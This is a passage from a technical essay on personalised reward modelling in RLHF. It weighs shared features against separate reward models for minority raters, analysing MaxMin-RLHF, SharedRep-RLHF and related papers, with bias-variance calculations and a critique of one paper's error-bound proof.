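Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if their choices match the majority's less than half the time. None of the five Reddit TLDR workers comes close to this threshold, so their data cannot be used to test how a method treats minority users. Nearly all the personalised methods that Dong and colleagues compared performed about equally well on this dataset.

The only clear minority user in these experiments is simulated. Eight reward models from PersonalLLM served as users, and one of them matched the majority's choices only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model failed to capture this user's preferences. A personalised model trained jointly on all eight users, with a learned representation of each, captured them only partly.

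This definition of a minority would also exclude someone like Femi, who cares only about avoiding tables. If other people's choices have nothing to do with tables, Femi agrees with them about half the time, and including Femi's own vote in the majority can only raise that rate. The definition therefore excludes people who judge by a separate criterion, even though shared features are more likely to misrepresent their preferences than those of people who want the opposite of what most people want.

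Shenfeld and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that shared features can help real new users. They recruited 28 volunteers and showed each one 30 prompts with two responses per prompt. They used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's normal answer and the other was a version personalised with those weights. The volunteers did not know about the change. They chose the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

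The features all came from simulated users, each with two traits from a list of seven, such as length. So the raters in the training data don't have to resemble the new user, or even be real, as long as they care about some of the same things. But the study did not include a version adjusted the same way for everyone. If most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o usually gives, a single reward model fitted to their choices might have done just as well.

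The width of the interval suggests that the volunteers' results varied a lot. If every volunteer had the same 67% chance of preferring the personalised version, their 420 test choices would give an interval of about 4.5 points either side, but the published interval is more than twice as wide. Assuming that Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it from the volunteers' individual win rates, those rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Luck in 15 choices would produce a standard deviation of only about 12 points, so the real differences between volunteers have a standard deviation of more than 20 points. If these differences are roughly normally distributed, about one volunteer in five would prefer GPT-4o's normal answer more often than the personalised one.

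## Shared features compared with separate models for a small group

When shared features fit a group badly, a developer could train a separate reward model on that group's comparisons alone. Other raters' preferences would then not affect what the model learns, but a small group may not supply enough data. If 1% of the raters in Community Alignment shared an unusual preference, these 36 people would supply about 2,400 comparisons at the median of 67 each. That is fewer than the 4,096 weights to fit in even a single linear layer on LoRe's frozen network.

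Such a group also shares most of its preferences with other raters. People who can't use tables still care about brevity, tone and clarity, and a shared model can learn features for these from other raters' comparisons. A separate model has to learn them again from 2,400 comparisons. It may learn them so badly that the group loses more than it gains from having its own criterion represented.

### Bias and variance

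Choosing between shared features and a separate model for a small group involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. Shared features give biased predictions for a group whose preferences they can't fully represent. A separate model can avoid this bias, but it estimates many weights from few comparisons, so its predictions depend heavily on which comparisons were collected.

Suppose all members of a group have the same reward, a weighted sum of $p = 100$ independent Gaussian inputs. Their reward differences have variance 1, and each comparison reveals one such difference plus noise that also has variance 1. (Real choices reveal less.) A separate model fits all 100 weights by least squares. The alternative fits weights on $d = 5$ features already learned from other people, which leave a share $b$ of the variance in the residual. With $N$ comparisons from the group, the average squared errors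 on new pairs are

$$\text{separate: } \frac{p}{N-p-1}, \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } b + \frac{(1+b)\,d}{N-d-1}.$$

If each member makes 50 comparisons, this gives:

| Members among the raters | Separate model | Shared features, 5% residual | Shared features, 64% residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.64 |

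With a 5% residual, shared features are better until the group has about 40 members. With a 64% residual, which is Emil's, a separate model performs as well once the group has five members. A developer therefore can't choose between them based on the group's size alone.

Two simplifications in this example favour the separate model. First, the residual stays fixed as the group grows, whereas in joint training a larger group is more likely to get a feature for its criterion. Second, the members all want the same thing, whereas real members differ, so a separate model that gives them all one reward is also biased.

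A developer can test both options on comparisons from the group that were held back from training, but for a small group this test is also imprecise. With 200 such comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points.

### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed separate reward models because a single one did badly for minorities. They trained a single model on data from two groups in different proportions. When the groups were the same size, its accuracy for one group was 70.4%. This fell to 48.8% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to about 72%.

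Their method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains one language model for everybody, aiming for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the language model and $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. In practice, each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise it.

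In a small test on film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

The objective compares reward levels between groups, but people's choices determine only differences in reward within each group, so they cannot show which group is worst off. A developer therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which involves a judgement about fairness.

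### SharedRep-RLHF

The language model can only help the worst-off group if that group's reward model is accurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF did worse for the minority as its share of the data shrank. They keep the worst-off objective but replace the separate reward models with

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \varphi(x,y),\, B w_u\rangle.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the output of a frozen network, the matrix $B$ turns it into shared features, and $w_u$ is the weight vector of group $u$. Training fits $B$ to everyone's comparisons. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so this is LoRe's formula with groups in place of individuals.

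The researchers compared the two methods on constructed groups and told both methods which group had made each comparison. For film reviews, the majority cared only about brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority put the other 80% on brevity and the minority put it on elaborate, step-by-step explanation. The table gives the final language model's average score by the minority's own criteria:

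| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared features | Mathematics: separate models | Mathematics: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A language model trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted how often each method's response beat that model's response when judged by the minority's criteria. On reviews, responses from the shared-features method won more often at every minority share of the data, by one to eight percentage points. On mathematics, shared features raised the win rate from 4.9% to 25.3% when the minority was 5% of the data, but lowered it from 31.7% to 22.8%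 when the minority was 20%.

The reviews are good evidence for pooling, since shared features did better than separate models at every group size. The mathematics results are too erratic to establish a bias-variance tradeoff, though they resemble one in that separate models take the lead once the minority is large enough. Separate models scored much lower with 5% of the data than with 1%, and shared features got worse as the minority grew. The published margins of error are at most 0.004, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

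These scores also depend on more than the reward models. When the minority was 1% of the reviews data, the majority's score was 0.445 with separate models and 0.693 with shared features. The majority's separate reward model had 99% of the data, so a shortage of comparisons is very unlikely to explain the lower score. More likely, much of the language model's training optimized for a badly estimated minority reward. Measuring the accuracy of the reward models directly would show how much of the improvement came from better features.

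The choice of groups also favoured shared features, because each pair of groups had a criterion in common. If sentiment and brevity are independent and equally variable, a model that captured only the majority's preference for brevity would agree with the minority on 63% of review pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues had used groups with nothing in common, one wanting positive reviews and the other short ones, to show the weakness of MaxMin-RLHF, but they left these groups out of the main comparison. That comparison therefore doesn't show how shared features would serve someone like Femi.

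In a third test, on dialogue, the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and partly about helpfulness, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, shared features raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329.

### Does every group's error shrink with the total data?

Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for shared features. For a separate model, the usual error bound shrinks with $N_u$, the number of comparisons from group $u$. Their Lemma 3.3 replaces this with $N$, the number from all groups together. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group satisfies

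$$\big\|\hat B\hat w_u - B w_u\big\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{p+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N} + \lambda L^2}.$$

The left-hand side is essentially the typical error in the group's predicted reward differences on pairs like those in the whole dataset. $\Sigma$ describes how the inputs vary between the compared responses, $p$ is the number of inputs, $L$ limits the length of $B$'s columns, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With $\lambda = 1/N$, the right-hand side falls to zero as $N$ grows.

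The lemma's guarantee for small groups cannot be right, because it fails for a group that supplied no comparisons. Such a group's weights don't appear in the training loss, so every choice of weights fits the data equally well. Suppose the true features are brevity and casualness, independent and each with variance 1, and the group cares only about brevity. Training could put all of the group's weight on casualness instead. The average squared error would then stay at 2 as the other groups make more comparisons, even though the lemma's bound falls to zero.

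The mistake is in the proof. Let $\Delta_u$ be the error in group $u$'s parameters, $x_i$ the difference in inputs for comparison $i$, and $v_i$ the noise in that choice. The proof correctly derives

$$\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_u\sum_{i\in u}\langle x_i,\Delta_u\rangle^2 \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_u\sum_{i\in u} v_i\,\langle x_i,\Delta_u\rangle.$$

It then takes $\Delta_u$ out of the sum on the right and treats the left-hand side the same way, which is valid only if every group has the same error. For a group with no comparisons, $\Delta_u$ doesn't appear in the inequality, so the inequality cannot bound it.

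The inequality does limit the average error over all comparisons, in which each group counts in proportion to its data. As with the bound of Barreto and colleagues, a small group's squared error can be $N/N_u$ times the average, or 100 times for a group with 1% of the data.

A second argument leads to the same conclusion. All the experiments had two groups and at least two features, so the shared model can use each group's parameter vector as a feature and give each group a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other. It can represent any pair of rewards that two separate models can, so its best fit to the data is the same as theirs. If the lemma were true, it would also hold for separate models, so they would not have the disadvantage it is meant to prove.

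So the experimental gains must come from how training proceeds. Gradient descent starts from arbitrary features and weights, and the majority's comparisons quickly improve $B$. The minority's reward uses the same $B$, so it probably improves somewhat too, before the minority's few comparisons have much effect. This helps when the groups have something in common, but the improvement isn't guaranteed.

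The paper's theorem that shared features outperform separate models and its estimate of how much data the method needs both rely on this lemma. Mukherjee and colleagues still say in the abstract of their March 2026 version that separate models are provably suboptimal for learning what groups have in common.

### What the person's own data must supply

An earlier analysis gives a more plausible guarantee. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study personal weights on shared features and measure how much reward a person loses compared with the best possible language model for them. With $T$ raters who make $n$ comparisons each, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the square of this loss is at most about

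$$\frac{d\,\log M}{nT} + \frac{d}{n}.$$

$M$ measures how many meaningfully different sets of reward models the method could learn. The first term mainly reflects the error from learning the features, which everyone's comparisons help reduce. The second is the error from learning one person's weights, which only that person's comparisons reduce. A similar bound holds for a new user with $n$ comparisons.

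Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case loss below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, however many other raters there are. (Their own upper bound for linear features is higher by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.) Pooling can therefore reduce the number of weights that must be learned from a person's own data from thousands to $d$, but not to zero.

The upper bound assumes everyone's reward is an exact weighted sum of the shared features, so it leaves out the residual, which is the main argument for separate models. It also requires the raters' weights to cover all $d$ directions about evenly, as in the theorem of Du and colleagues, so it gives little assurance about a criterion that few raters hold.

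Park and colleagues propose clustering for people with too few comparisons to estimate even $d$ weights. The method learns $K$ weight vectors on the shared features and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. The bound on the total loss has one part that grows with $K$, because each cluster needs data, and another that shrinks, because people resemble their cluster more closely. As with the number of features, developers who choose $K$ to minimise this bound have little reason to add a cluster for a small group.

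### Sharing part of a larger change

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that common features can represent everyone. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which is unrelated to LoRe), an efficient way to fine-tune a network. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In the paper's version, the change for person $i$ is $B W_i$, where everyone shares $B$ and each person has their own $W_i$. Because the change happens inside the network, $W_i$ can alter what the network responds to, which weights on already computed features cannot do.

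This flexibility requires more data. Liu and colleagues give formulas for how many comparisons each person needs under different designs. The table applies these formulas, without constants, logarithms and the desired accuracy, to a matrix with $p = 4{,}096$ rows and $c = 4{,}096$ columns, with $d = 32$ and $T = 1{,}000$ raters. For shared features, as in the method of Park and colleagues, $c$ is 1.

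| Design | Data per person grows with | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full fine-tuning | $pc$ | 16.8 million |
| Separate low-rank changes | $d(p+c)$ | 262,000 |
| Low-rank changes with shared $B$ | $d(p/T + c)$ | 131,000 |
| Weights on shared features | $d(p/T + 1)$ | 163 |

Sharing $B$ only halves the requirement in this example, because every person still has a full $W_i$. Real training needs far fewer comparisons than these values suggest. Still, the ranking helps explain why RFM and LoRe can adapt to a new user with a few dozen comparisons or fewer, while this design is better suited to people or groups with thousands of comparisons.

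The bound for person $i$ includes a term $b_i$, the squared distance between the change that person needs and the closest change the best shared $B$ allows. This term corresponds to the residual. Liu and colleagues also bound the average loss over all raters, with a single term for the whole pool in place of the individual $b_i$. Their theory therefore covers people whom the shared part doesn't fit, but the bound for those people is weaker.

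Both groups of researchers tested their methods on the five busiest Reddit TLDR workers, with 5,373 training comparisons from each. Park and colleagues froze the first 70% of the language model's layers and used them as the shared representation. With Llama 3 8B, an open language model, both personalised and clustered models were significantly more accurate than a single reward model. But the frozen layers were not trained on the raters' comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test whether one rater's data improves the features for another.

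The experiment by Liu and colleagues tests this. With Llama 3 8B, their best version predicted 74.7% of test comparisons correctly, against 73.3% for the best competing method. With GPT-J, an older model, the figures were 66.9% and 66.1%. These gains are small relative to the margin of error, which is about one percentage point for each figure with 6,190 test comparisons. Still, sharing $B$ worked better than separate low-rank changes for most of the five raters, even though each had thousands of comparisons. This supports pooling for raters with similar tastes, but none of the five is a minority user by the definition of Dong and colleagues.

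### Adding a correction to shared features

A developer can also combine the two approaches by keeping the shared features and fitting a group-specific correction to them, with a penalty on its size. When the group has little data, the penalty keeps the correction small and the model relies on the shared features. As the group's data grows, the correction can become large enough to override the shared features.

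In the example with 100 inputs and a 5% residual, a group of 40 had a squared error of 0.053 with either approach. If the residual is spread evenly over the inputs that the shared features miss, a well-chosen penalty reduces this to about 0.03. For a group of ten, the penalty gives an error of about 0.05, compared with 0.06 from shared features alone and 0.25 from a separate model. The developer has to choose the penalty using held-out comparisons from the group itself, because a penalty chosen to work best on average over all raters would suit the majority, who need little or no correction.
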